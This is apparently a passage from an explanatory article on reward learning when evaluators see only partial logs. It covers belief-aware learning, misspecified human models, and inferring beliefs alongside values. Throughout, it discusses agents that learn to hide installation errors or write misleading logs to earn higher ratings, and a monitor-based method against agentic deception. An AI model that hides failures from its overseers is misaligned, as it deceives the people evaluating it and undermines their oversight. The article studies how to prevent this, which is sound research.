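The naive learner succeeds here because it assumes that outcomes that look alike are equally good, which is true in this case. This is a strong assumption about the evaluator's values, and in the log example it led the agent to hide errors. A belief-aware learner drops the assumption but has nothing to replace it with. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learning methods that tend to find safe return functions among the compatible ones, or for agents that act conservatively when those functions conflict.

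Acting conservatively can also lose reward. In the case of the unreported skip, the feedback is compatible with a skip being arbitrarily bad, as long as a hidden error is correspondingly good. An agent that always prepared for the worst case compatible with the feedback would therefore choose the visible error, worth −4, over a skip, worth 0, unless the designer limited how bad a skip could be. It would give up reward to make its behaviour clear to the evaluator, much like an agent that overjustifies.

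### The 2024 experiment

Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning on the CUDA and NumPy tasks, using the simulated evaluator and fitting procedure described earlier, and trained a naive learner for comparison. The penalty for hiding a failure or producing a needlessly long log was 1 point.

Every policy began by installing the driver or Python, so the results differ only in what the agent did next.

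| Task and chance of success | What the evaluator suspects behind a short log | Best next action | Naive learner | Belief-aware learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Hidden failure, 50% | Install with normal log | Install with errors hidden | Install with errors hidden |
| CUDA, 10% | Hidden failure, 90% | Stop | Install with normal log | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 90% | Install with default log | Stop | Install with default log |
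| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 10% | Install with default log | Install with long log | Install with default log |

The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three of the four settings, and the naive learner found it in none. Each learner ran ten times per setting, and all ten runs produced the same policy.

The NumPy results match the theorem's prediction, since that task has no ambiguity. The naive learner made opposite mistakes with a trusting and a sceptical evaluator, while the belief-aware learner chose the same action for both because it could account for how much each trusted a short log.

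In the first CUDA setting, Lang and colleagues attribute the failure to the remaining ambiguity. The two best actions were also close in value. Installing with a normal log is worth 3.5 points on average, and hiding errors is worth 3. If the evaluator thinks open and hidden successes are equally likely, a learner will rank these actions in the wrong order when it overvalues the hidden success by slightly more than half a point and undervalues the open one by the same amount. These errors are small compared with the range of true returns in this task, which runs from −6 to 11.

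The second CUDA setting has the same kind of ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The learner may have needed less luck because the gap between the two best actions was wider. Stopping is worth 1 point and the next best action −2.5, so the learned values had to be wrong by more than 3.5 points to change the decision. But the ambiguity allows errors that large, and nothing in the method prevents them.

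When the agent correctly stopped in this setting, its evaluator suspected a hidden failure and underestimated its return by 5.4 points on average. Belief-aware learning can therefore produce an agent that does what the evaluator wants while the evaluator thinks it is doing badly. A company that judged the training by its evaluators' ratings would conclude that the training had failed.

Lang and colleagues chose settings in which their calculations predict that naive learning fails, so the score of three to nothing does not estimate how often the correction helps. If the CUDA installation instead worked half the time and the evaluator gave a hidden failure a probability of 90%, the naive learner would choose the best action, by the paper's formula. The belief-aware learner would still face the ambiguity and might do worse, but the paper reports no belief-aware run for this case.

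The simulated evaluator made choices using the formula the learner assumed, so the experiment can't show whether the method would work with people, who may average differently or not at all. It also doesn't test whether a designer could write down a usable belief matrix, because the researchers defined the evaluator's beliefs themselves.

### Tests since then

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a larger test of belief-aware learning as of December 2026. Lang and Forré describe their follow-up as theoretical and refer to the 2024 results as "theoretical toy examples". Zolnouri and Cayci simulate reward learning with inaccurate beliefs, but the beliefs are the learner's own. *RLHS* (2025) studies people who mispredict how an AI system's advice will turn out for them, and treats this as a separate problem.

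In the closest large experiment, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a second language model, the monitor, instead of modelling beliefs. They argue that belief modelling requires someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't extend to open-ended tasks. The monitor reads the agent's whole trajectory and points out deception. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses reward when the verifier confirms one.

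Li and colleagues tested this method on language models with four to eight billion parameters. The method beat the strongest alternative by 26% at reducing deception in a role-playing task. It also beat the strongest alternatives at succeeding without deception, by about 15% on a search task and about 40% on a shopping task. Those alternatives were other reinforcement learning and monitoring methods, so the results are not evidence for or against belief-aware learning.

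Both approaches need a program that can access the full trajectory during training. In Li and colleagues' method, the monitor has to recognise descriptions of deception, and the verifier has to be reliable enough to confirm it. A belief-aware learner needs neither a monitor nor a verifier, but it does need an accurate account of what the evaluator believed and a task in which the remaining ambiguity is harmless.

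## What happens when the assumed beliefs are wrong?

A belief-aware learner with the wrong belief model can predict every choice correctly and still get the evaluator's values wrong. In the constructed log example, the evaluator gives a hidden error a probability of 1/4 after seeing an empty log, and therefore values the log at −1.5. Suppose the learner assumes a probability of q instead. With the value of a skip set to 0, it solves q · H = −1.5 and infers

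H = −1.5 / q

If q is 1/4, this gives the correct value of −6. If q is 1/2, it gives −3, and a hidden error looks better than a visible one, which is worth −4. An agent trained on these values would hide the error from a failed installation whenever it could.

### Too much suspicion, or too little

| Assumed probability of a hidden error, q | Inferred value of a hidden error | What the agent does with an error |
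|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −30 | Shows it |
| 0.125 | −12 | Shows it |
| 0.25 (correct) | −6 | Shows it |
| 0.375 | −4 | Either |
| 0.5 | −3 | Hides it |
| 1 | −1.5 | Hides it |

The ranking flips once q exceeds 0.375, so overestimating the evaluator's suspicion is the dangerous mistake here. The evaluator marked the empty log down by only 1.5 points, so a learner that thinks they strongly suspected a hidden error must conclude that they didn't mind one very much. At q = 1, it assigns a hidden error the same value as the naive learner does.

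The ratio between the assumed and the actual probability matters more than the difference. If the evaluator's actual probability is p and the assumed one is q, the learner infers −6 · p/q, and the ranking flips once q is more than one and a half times p. For an evaluator who gives a hidden error a 2% chance, assuming anything over 3% flips the ranking, and few designers could tell a 2% evaluator from a 3% one.

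Underestimating the suspicion is safer in this example, but it can also make the agent reject useful actions. Suppose a new way of installing the package works 80% of the time and otherwise fails without leaving a trace. If a success is worth 5 and a hidden failure is worth −6, the average value is 0.8 · 5 − 0.2 · 6 = 2.8, so the agent should use it. With q at 0.05, the learner would value a hidden failure at −30 and estimate the average as 0.8 · 5 − 0.2 · 30 = −2, so the agent would skip the installation.

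If the learner overestimates the probability that the evaluator gave to a good hidden outcome, it undervalues that outcome and the agent neglects it. In Lang and colleagues' NumPy task, an evaluator who gives a quiet installation a probability of 0.1 judges the short log to be 0.5 points better than stopping. If the learner assumed 0.9, it would infer that NumPy adds about 0.6 points instead of 5. Half of all attempts fail and lose a point, so a quiet attempt would look worse than no attempt.

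More data would not reveal the mistake in the log example. With any q above zero, the learner can match all the evaluator's choice frequencies exactly, so its training loss is the same as with the correct belief model. Only q = 0 leads to a contradiction, because a skip would then have to be worth 0 in one log and −1.5 in another.

### A guarantee for small errors

Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the belief matrix cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that there is no ambiguity. Their learner picks the return function whose expected returns, under the assumed beliefs, come closest to the evaluator's. The bound is

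‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

Here G̃ is the inferred return function, ρ is a limit on the size of the error in the belief matrix, and ‖G‖ is the length of the list of true returns, treated as a vector. The constant Q depends on the evaluator's real beliefs. It can be written as

Q = (L / s²) · (12 · L² / s² + 1)

where L and s are the largest and smallest factors by which the belief matrix can stretch a return function when it turns returns into expected returns. The same bound applies to the error in the average return of any policy. A policy that is best by the inferred returns can therefore fall short of the truly best one by at most twice the bound.

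The constant is large when s is small because some change in the returns would then barely affect the evaluator's judgements. The learner has to amplify this faint signal, which also amplifies any error in the beliefs. If s were zero, the change would have no effect, and the feedback would be ambiguous. When s is small compared with L, halving it makes the constant about sixteen times as large. The belief error that the theorem allows also shrinks, roughly in proportion to s².

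In the log example, L is 1 and s is about 0.2, which gives a constant of about 8,000. The theorem covers values of q only up to about 0.257. At that limit, the learner's error is 0.16 points, while the bound is more than 500. For an evaluator who gives a hidden error a 5% chance, the constant would be about seven million.

The paper also gives a tighter bound for square belief matrices. Adapted to this example, it covers q up to about 0.32 and allows an error of up to 37 points, although the actual error is 1.3. Neither bound extends to the point where the ranking flips. The theorem shows that improving the belief model eventually leads to the right returns, but a designer could not use it to decide when the model is good enough.

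### Quirks that fall on the data

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study any error in a model of how people act, including errors about their beliefs. Their learner uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations of a task instead of comparisons. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the assumed and actual action probabilities agree and grows as they differ more.

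The first result is discouraging and applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any data set and any assumed model, it is possible to construct a demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but whose true reward is so far from the one the learner infers that the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a learner infers a single unknown reward parameter from one recorded action, which is a number between 0 and 1. The demonstrator acts as the learner's model predicts unless the parameter is below 0.001. In that case, they give a billion times the usual weight to actions in a tiny window around the recorded one. The window can be so narrow that the demonstrator's overall behaviour hardly changes. But a learner that knew about this exception would take the recorded action as strong evidence that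 the parameter is below 0.001, while a learner that didn't know would have no reason to think so.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the actions that happen to be in the data. They then prove a positive result for demonstrators whose behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the parameters, is a single hill with a minimum curvature c. An action that has become less attractive as a reward rises can't become attractive again as it rises further. Under this condition,

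average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) · average divergence between the model and the person

The paper applies this to demonstrators with false beliefs about the effects of their actions. The divergence is then at most 2 · |A| · R / (1 − γ)² times the largest error in the believed probabilities, where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest possible reward and γ the discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 800. Like Lang and colleagues' constant, it is too large to be very useful in practice.

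The logistic choice rule for comparisons meets part of this condition automatically. The logarithm of each choice probability is concave in the rewards, so an evaluator who follows the rule can't have a quirk like the one above. But the curve is completely flat along an ambiguity, and nearly flat when the evaluator assigns little probability to the hidden outcome. The curvature c and the factor s therefore measure much the same thing.

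Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the learned reward grow in practice as the assumed behaviour departs from the actual behaviour. In three small grid worlds, simulated demonstrators chose between a distant goal and a nearer, less valuable waypoint, with lava in the way. Some underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction, and others cared too little about later rewards. In a moon-landing game, some misjudged the engine's power and others had not finished learning to play. In all the tests, small differences between assumed and actual behaviour led to small errors in the learned reward.

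The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's model of the player started out near-perfect and gradually became more like the imitation, and the reward error fell as it did. This is encouraging, since the players' mistakes were real and may well have come from false beliefs. But the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and its model moved straight towards the right answer. A designer guessing at an evaluator's beliefs doesn't know which changes would bring the model closer to the truth.

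### The right kind of mistake

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares learners that have a correct model of a person's bias with learners that make the usual assumption that the person's choices are Boltzmann-rational. All the people are simulated. Each bias changes one part of how a planner calculates the value of its options, such as the probability it assigns to each outcome or how far ahead it plans.

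A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality sometimes gave the true reward function a lower probability after observing a biased person's behaviour than before. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The learner assumes the person considered both and infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that knew the person was short-sighted but had the wrong formula for it. By analogy, a designer who recognises that evaluators suspect hidden errors might get most of the benefit of modelling that suspicion without knowing how strong it is. But a better estimate may not change the agent's behaviour. In the log example, a learner that assumes q = 1/2 estimates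 −3, which is closer to the true value than the naive learner's −1.5, but the agent still hides errors.

Optimism, one of the biases in the study, is harder for a belief-aware learner to handle. Chan and colleagues model it by multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(ω · value) and rescaling, so people think bad outcomes less likely because they are bad. Suppose the evaluator of the empty log is slightly optimistic, with ω = 0.1. Their probability of a hidden error falls from 0.25 to about 0.15, and they value the log at about −0.9. A learner that still assumes 0.25 infers a value of −3.7 for a hidden error, and the agent hides errors.

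If a hidden error were worth −20 instead of −6, the same evaluator would give it a probability of only 4%, and the learner would infer a value of −3.5. Making the error much worse would therefore slightly raise the value the learner infers.

People may also fail to notice an option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets learns that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, an evaluator might skim a log and miss the line with the error. The designer knows that the line was on the screen but doesn't know whether the evaluator noticed it.

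Freedman and colleagues simulated four grid worlds with lava and measured how much value a robot lost when it was wrong about which options a person had chosen from. The typical loss was zero, because the robot usually ended up with the same plan. Some mistakes also cancel out. If the person would pick the same option from either of two sets, and each set is equally likely to be the real one or the assumed one, the average loss is exactly zero.

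The worst losses came when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could choose the best option, and the person also had options that the robot did not know about. The average loss in these cases was about 2 and the maximum was almost 25, while the maximum for the two most similar kinds of mistake was below 2. In one case, the person had only bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, so it inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava.

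The paper suggests assuming that people had many options, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. A similar assumption about beliefs, that the evaluator considered more possibilities than they did, can backfire. If the evaluator never thinks of a hidden error, they value an empty log at 0. A learner that assumes they had even a slight suspicion of one infers that a hidden error is also worth 0, the same as a skip.

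### When the learner reconstructs the beliefs

Zolnouri and Cayci show how errors in beliefs build up over time and then affect the rewards. In their setting, the beliefs are the learner's own Bayesian estimates of a hidden state, based on an imperfect model of the environment.

A wrong model adds a new error at every step, and Bayesian updating can amplify the old ones. To keep the total under control, the paper requires that

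α = (1 − κ_P) · (4 − 3 · κ_Φ) < 1

κ_P measures how quickly the influence of the environment's past states fades. It is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two current states under the same action, and ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical probabilities). κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap between the observations that two states produce. If the condition holds, the average error in the beliefs never exceeds 1 / (1 − α) times the error that a single step can add. This multiplier is 2 when α is 0.5 and 10 when α is 0.9.

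Installing software does not meet this condition. If the agent stops, an installed driver stays installed and a missing one stays missing, so the next states don't overlap and α is at least 1. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too strict for environments that are nearly deterministic or slow to forget. Many tasks that people give software agents are probably like this, since they are meant to change something permanently.

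The error in the inferred reward has a bound with three parts:

- Sampling error comes from having a limited number of comparisons, and shrinks with the square root of that number.
- Belief error comes from the learner's inaccurate estimates of the hidden states.
- Regularisation error comes from a small term that keeps the calculation stable when the data say little about some part of the reward.

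With the paper's recommended amount of regularisation, the last two parts shrink with the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires reducing the belief error to a quarter. The number of comparisons worth collecting is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the belief error, because beyond that number these two parts dominate the bound.

The bound also worsens quickly as trajectories get longer. Both the sampling and the belief parts contain a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible return. In the paper's reward experiment, which uses ten-step trajectories, this factor is about 10. With a hundred steps and the same rewards per step, it would be almost 500 million.

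Zolnouri and Cayci tested each stage separately on synthetic data. In the first experiment, they ran the belief updates with a correct model of an environment with 20 hidden states and with a slightly wrong one. The difference between the two sets of beliefs grew and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. It was larger when α was higher and roughly proportional to the error in the model.

The second experiment tested the method for learning the environment model. After 20 rounds, the typical error fell to 42% of its starting value, compared with 29% for a version that approximated unlimited data. The researchers chose the five test environments because they met the theory's requirements, so the result does not show how often the method would work in other environments.

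The third experiment used choices generated from exact beliefs but gave the learner versions of those beliefs with a known amount of error. It used between 10 and 50,000 comparisons, with 100 runs of each setting. More comparisons reduced the reward error, and larger belief errors generally increased it. The measured reward error always stayed below the theoretical bound. No people took part in any of the experiments.

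The learner's estimates match an evaluator's beliefs only if the evaluator saw the same observations and actions, knows how the environment and the observations work, and updates their beliefs perfectly. The paper assumes that evaluators choose according to the beliefs such a person would have. Even then, the estimate for each step uses only what had been observed up to that step, but someone who reads a whole log before judging it would revise their view of the early steps after seeing the later ones.

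If the evaluator's beliefs are false, a better environment model can make reward learning worse, as it did for the learner that used the true rate of hidden errors. The last stage of the proof still seems to hold, because it requires the learner's beliefs to be close to those behind the evaluator's choices, whether or not those beliefs are true. But the learner would need some other way to estimate the evaluator's beliefs.

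### Do the results conflict?

Hong and colleagues' two theorems are compatible because the negative one concerns a demonstrator chosen to make a fixed data set misleading, while the positive one concerns an average over the data a well-behaved demonstrator might produce.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are much less optimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that very mild errors in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also criticise Hong and colleagues' analysis for assuming that only one reward function fits the data best, relying on log-concavity without establishing when it holds, and measuring errors by the distance between reward parameters.

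The measure used to compare reward functions matters. A value of −3.9 for a hidden error makes hiding an error better than showing it, while the nearby value of −4.1 makes hiding it worse. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the numbers a lot but leaves the best policy the same. Skalse and Abate therefore use a measure that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Hong and colleagues had avoided judging rewards by the policies they produce, because some environments greatly amplify small differences between rewards.

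A designer mainly needs the inferred values to rank outcomes correctly. As q rises past 0.375 in the log example, the inferred value of a hidden error changes smoothly, but the agent abruptly switches from showing errors to hiding them and loses 2 points each time. Training also tends to favor policies that benefit from ranking mistakes, because it selects for the highest inferred return. A mistake in the inferred values that is small on average can still do harm if it makes one bad outcome look best.

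Lang and colleagues' bound covers every policy, so it avoids part of this problem. But it assumes that the evaluator averages over explanations and follows the logistic choice rule exactly, so only the probabilities in the belief matrix can be wrong. Most of the negative results are about people who don't follow the assumed rule.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much depends on the Boltzmann rule when people are still learning a task. If the reward learner can assume only that people's average performance approaches the best possible, their behaviour reveals which action they prefer in each state but nothing general about how they value the other actions. If people also follow the Boltzmann rule, the reward learner can bound the error in its estimate of every reward, depending on how often they visited each state. The paper points out that following the rule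 perfectly would require people to know the value of every action, which people who are still learning do not.

The positive results therefore depend on feedback that responds clearly to every value that matters, a choice rule that is at least approximately right, and assumptions about the evaluator's beliefs that are already close to the truth. A designer can check the first condition in advance, just as they can check for the ambiguity. They can also repeat the inference for every belief they consider plausible and see whether the best policy changes. If they were confident that q lay between 0.2 and 0.35, the inferred value of a hidden error would range from −7.5 to about −4.3, and the agent would always show its errors. If q could be as high as 0.5, they would need better evidence about what the evaluator believed.

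## Can the evaluator's beliefs be learned from their behaviour?

A designer who doesn't know what the evaluator believed could try to infer it from the same choices that reveal the evaluator's values. In the constructed log example, those choices determine only the product q · H = −1.5, where q is the evaluator's probability of a hidden error and H is the value of that error. An evaluator with q = 1/4 and H = −6 therefore makes the same choices as one with q = 1/2 and H = −3, even though the first wants the agent to show its errors and the second would rather it hid them.

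The feedback rules out some values. A probability can't exceed 1, so H is at most −1.5, and a hidden error must be worse than a skip whatever the evaluator believes. But the comparisons give no evidence about whether q is above or below 0.375, which determines whether the agent should hide its errors.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases, false beliefs and mistakes in reasoning. Even if a learner knows exactly how the person would act in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.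 So whatever an agent does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some compatible reward function.

A learner that prefers simple explanations will not necessarily reject silly ones like this planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, some silly explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. For example, the person might want nothing and act out of fixed habit, or want at every moment to do exactly what they are doing. Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to produce.

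Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If someone pursues their goals with a few known biases, the learner can reverse the sign of every reward and assume that the person aims for low rewards. The two reversals cancel, so the predicted behaviour is the same, and they add almost nothing to the program's length. These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the silly ones.

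They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that can't be learned from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

### When only the beliefs are unknown

A belief-aware learner assumes a choice rule, so only the evaluator's beliefs and values are unknown. The rule excludes an evaluator who wants nothing, because such an evaluator would pick at random under it.

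If the evaluator's beliefs can be anything, their behaviour doesn't rule out the possibility that their values are reversed. Suppose a second evaluator values a skip at 0, a visible error at 4 and a hidden error at 6, the exact opposite of the original evaluator. They also misread the logs, taking "Skipped" to mean a visible error and "Error" to mean a skip, and they give a hidden error a probability of 5/12 when the log is empty. They therefore value the "Skipped", "Error" and empty logs at 4, 0 and 2.5. The original evaluator values the same logs at 0, −4 and −1.5. Each of these is lower by 4, so both evaluators make the same choices.

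The same method works for any return function whose best and worst trajectories are at least as far apart as the evaluator's highest- and lowest-valued logs. The learner can explain each log's value as a mixture of the best and worst trajectories. If β is also unknown, the method works for any return function that isn't constant.

If we assume that evaluators understand a log that plainly states what happened, we can exclude the upside-down evaluator. This assumption is modest, and a designer can check it by asking a few questions. It fixes the value of a visible error at 4 below a skip and leaves only q and H undetermined. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't determine them, because q = 1/2 and H = −3 are no more complicated than q = 1/4 and H = −6.

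Economists who infer preferences from sequences of decisions have the same difficulty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work and its counterpart in machine learning. By their count, a problem with ten states and three actions has 321 unknowns, 300 of which describe what the person thinks each action leads to. The person's behaviour provides only 20 numbers. They conclude that rewards and beliefs cannot both be recovered without further restrictions.

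Most research in both fields avoids having to learn beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that never model the environment implicitly make the same assumption. The assumption fails when the evaluator is misinformed, as it did for the learner in the log example that used the true rate of hidden errors.

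### Inferring both at once

The model in Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe about the world, how randomly they act and how they weigh the future against the present. It calculates how likely each would be to act as observed, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each, which keeps several explanations open instead of choosing one.

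Some of these people discount hyperbolically. They divide the value of a reward by 1 + k · d, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias, so they can choose a nearby temptation over a better option further away. Only some of them foresee that they will be tempted.

In one example, Beth takes a long way round to a vegetarian café. If she knows which restaurants are open, she is probably avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route. But a noodle shop on her way is closed. If she didn't know that, she might have wanted noodles and settled for the café after finding the shop closed. Under the model, if Beth firmly believed the shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence about whether she likes noodles. As in the log example, the behaviour shows how the belief and the preference are related, but doesn't determine either.

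The answer then depends on the learner's starting assumptions. Suppose a learner in the log example starts by treating all values of q between 0 and 1, and all values of H between −10 and 0, as equally likely. After unlimited comparisons, it would be 52% sure that the evaluator minds a hidden error less than a visible one. If its range for H had extended down to −20, it would be 38% sure. Such a learner at least remains uncertain, and a cautious designer could have it ask for help.

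Evans and colleagues compared their model with people's judgements in three experiments. In one, 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had gone to the café before, and they rated explanations about temptation highest. In another, participants without this background explained a route in their own words. Thirty-one explained the route of a walker who ended up at the doughnut shop, and 40 explained Beth's. The model and the participants agreed on the three most likely of four kinds of explanation, and both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation.

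The third experiment showed someone choosing the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 participants thought so. This close match means little, since 54% is 27 people against 23, and the share of people who hold an opinion isn't the same as a probability. All three experiments also compare the model with other people's guesses about an invented character, whose real preferences nobody can check, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

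Other work on inferring mental states often treats either a person's goals or their beliefs as known. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring a person's goal and the history of their beliefs together, but then assumes that the person knows the environment perfectly. *MMToM-QA* (2024) tests how well AI models infer beliefs given a goal, or goals given a belief. For example, if someone is looking for an object and walks past a container without checking it, they probably don't think the object is inside. This inference depends on knowing that they are looking for that object.

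### Tasks with known goals

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) infers a person's beliefs about how the world works from their actions in several tasks with known rewards. It assumes that people act almost optimally for the world as they imagine it, so an odd action reveals a mistaken belief about how the world works. The algorithm searches for one set of imagined rules, shared by all the tasks, under which the person's actions would have made sense. It can then use these rules to infer unknown rewards in new tasks.

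Behaviour on one task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs. If someone always heads for the same target, their actions are consistent with a belief that every action leads straight to it. Tasks with different targets rule out that explanation. Learning an evaluator's beliefs about what produced a log would require similar variety. If five trajectories could have produced the log, the evaluator's beliefs contain four unknown probabilities, since the five must sum to one, and the learner would need at least four suitably different sets of known values to find them.

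In a simulated grid world, the method learned accurate rewards from people with false beliefs. A learner that tried to infer rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues say their own algorithm could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that the right beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

They also tested the method on 12 people playing a moon-landing game with nine possible landing sites. According to the learned model, people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant then replaced each action with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

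Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned beliefs were accurate, since nobody can observe the real ones. The result is suggestive, but the assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. The learned rules also had at most seven adjustable numbers, and modelling beliefs about everything a software agent might have done would take far more.

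In sport, researchers can know the values without arranging them. Rawat and Rust describe research, co-written by Rust, on where professional tennis players aim their serves. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers can set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With some further assumptions about the form of the server's beliefs, they can then use the choice of direction to infer what the server believes about the chances of winning with each serve. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' suboptimal choices.

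### Learning the bias from examples

The methods so far need a designer to specify what kind of mistake people make. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn this from data. They used a neural network as the planner and trained it on 8,000 routes through small simulated mazes. The twelve simulated demonstrators included short-sighted ones and *overconfident* ones, who overestimated the probability of each move's most likely result. Half of the demonstrators also made random errors.

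In one version, the network learned the bias from 7,000 routes with known rewards and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Another version had no known rewards, but its network started out imitating an optimal planner, on the assumption that people are roughly competent. The researchers then planned the best route for the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward that route earned.

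| What the learner assumes or learns | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 80% |
| Learns the bias, with some known rewards | 90% |
| Learns bias and rewards, starting near-optimal | 85–86%, depending on the training method |
| Learns bias and rewards from scratch | −4% to 3%, depending on the training method |

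The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. In mazes with rearranged walls, one of the learners that started from scratch predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, and no other learner predicted more than 64%. But its inferred rewards earned less than 3% of the maximum. Accurate predictions, even in new situations, therefore don't show that a learner has separated what people want from how they think.

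The averages are also weak evidence about false beliefs, because much of the benefit came from handling random errors. When the demonstrators made no random errors, learning the bias from known rewards earned 82% for the overconfident demonstrator and 87% for the underconfident one. Assuming the demonstrator was optimal earned 88% in both cases.

Shah and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the network, which plans only approximately. With an exact planner and an optimal demonstrator, the inferred rewards scored 98% instead of about 87%. Better networks should reduce this approximation loss, but they would not help the learner that starts from scratch, because it already predicts well. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between learning biases freely and building in known ones.

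### Evaluators who are still learning

Evaluators' beliefs may also change while the data are being collected. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives a guarantee for people who follow the Boltzmann rule and whose reward estimates approach the truth. The algorithm counts how often a person chooses each action and converts the frequencies into rewards. Its error comes partly from the limited number of choices and partly from the person's early mistakes. If the person learns quickly enough, both parts of the error shrink towards zero on average.

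But those people see the reward after each action. An evaluator who reads empty logs and never finds out what happened has nothing to learn from, so a false belief can last indefinitely. If they do find out, their beliefs may change, and the learner has to track the change. Suppose the evaluator's suspicion rises from 1/4 to 1/2 halfway through, while H stays at −6. They now value the empty log at −3, and a learner that still assumed 1/4 would infer from their later choices that H is −12.

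From the doubling in the log's value, a learner that knew neither probability could infer only that the suspicion had doubled. A rise from 1/3 to 2/3 would fit equally well.

### Data that separate beliefs from values

A change in belief is much more useful if the designer causes it. If the designer tells the evaluator that half of all empty logs hide an error, and the evaluator believes this, the later value of −3 gives H = −3 / 0.5 = −6. The evaluator's original suspicion can then be calculated from the earlier value of −1.5, as −1.5 / −6 = 1/4.

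A hint of known strength can work too. Suppose a warning light comes on three times as often after a hidden error as after a silent skip, and the evaluator knows this. By Bayes' rule, the light triples the odds of a hidden error. An evaluator who starts with a probability of 1/4 moves to 1/2, and their value for the log doubles from −1.5 to −3. One who starts at 1/2 moves to 3/4, and their value changes only by a factor of 1.5. The learner can calculate q from this factor, and then H from q.

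This relies on the evaluator using the hint correctly. If they treated it as only doubling the odds, their suspicion would rise from 1/4 to 0.4 and they would value the log at −2.4. A learner that assumed the hint had its full effect would infer a starting suspicion of about 0.44 and an H of about −3.4, and the agent would hide its errors.

Rawat and Rust report that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant, provided the learner knows how the person thinks each environment works. A person's mistakes can also be informative if the learner knows about them. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the learner can't tell from their choice which one is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

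Designers can also show evaluators the full record of some runs. An evaluator who can see that an error was hidden would prefer a visible error about 88% of the time, which gives H = −6 directly. Dividing −1.5 by −6 then gives q = 1/4. Even if the learner already knew q, it would need about eleven comparisons between the empty log and the reported skip to estimate H as precisely as it could from one fully observed comparison.

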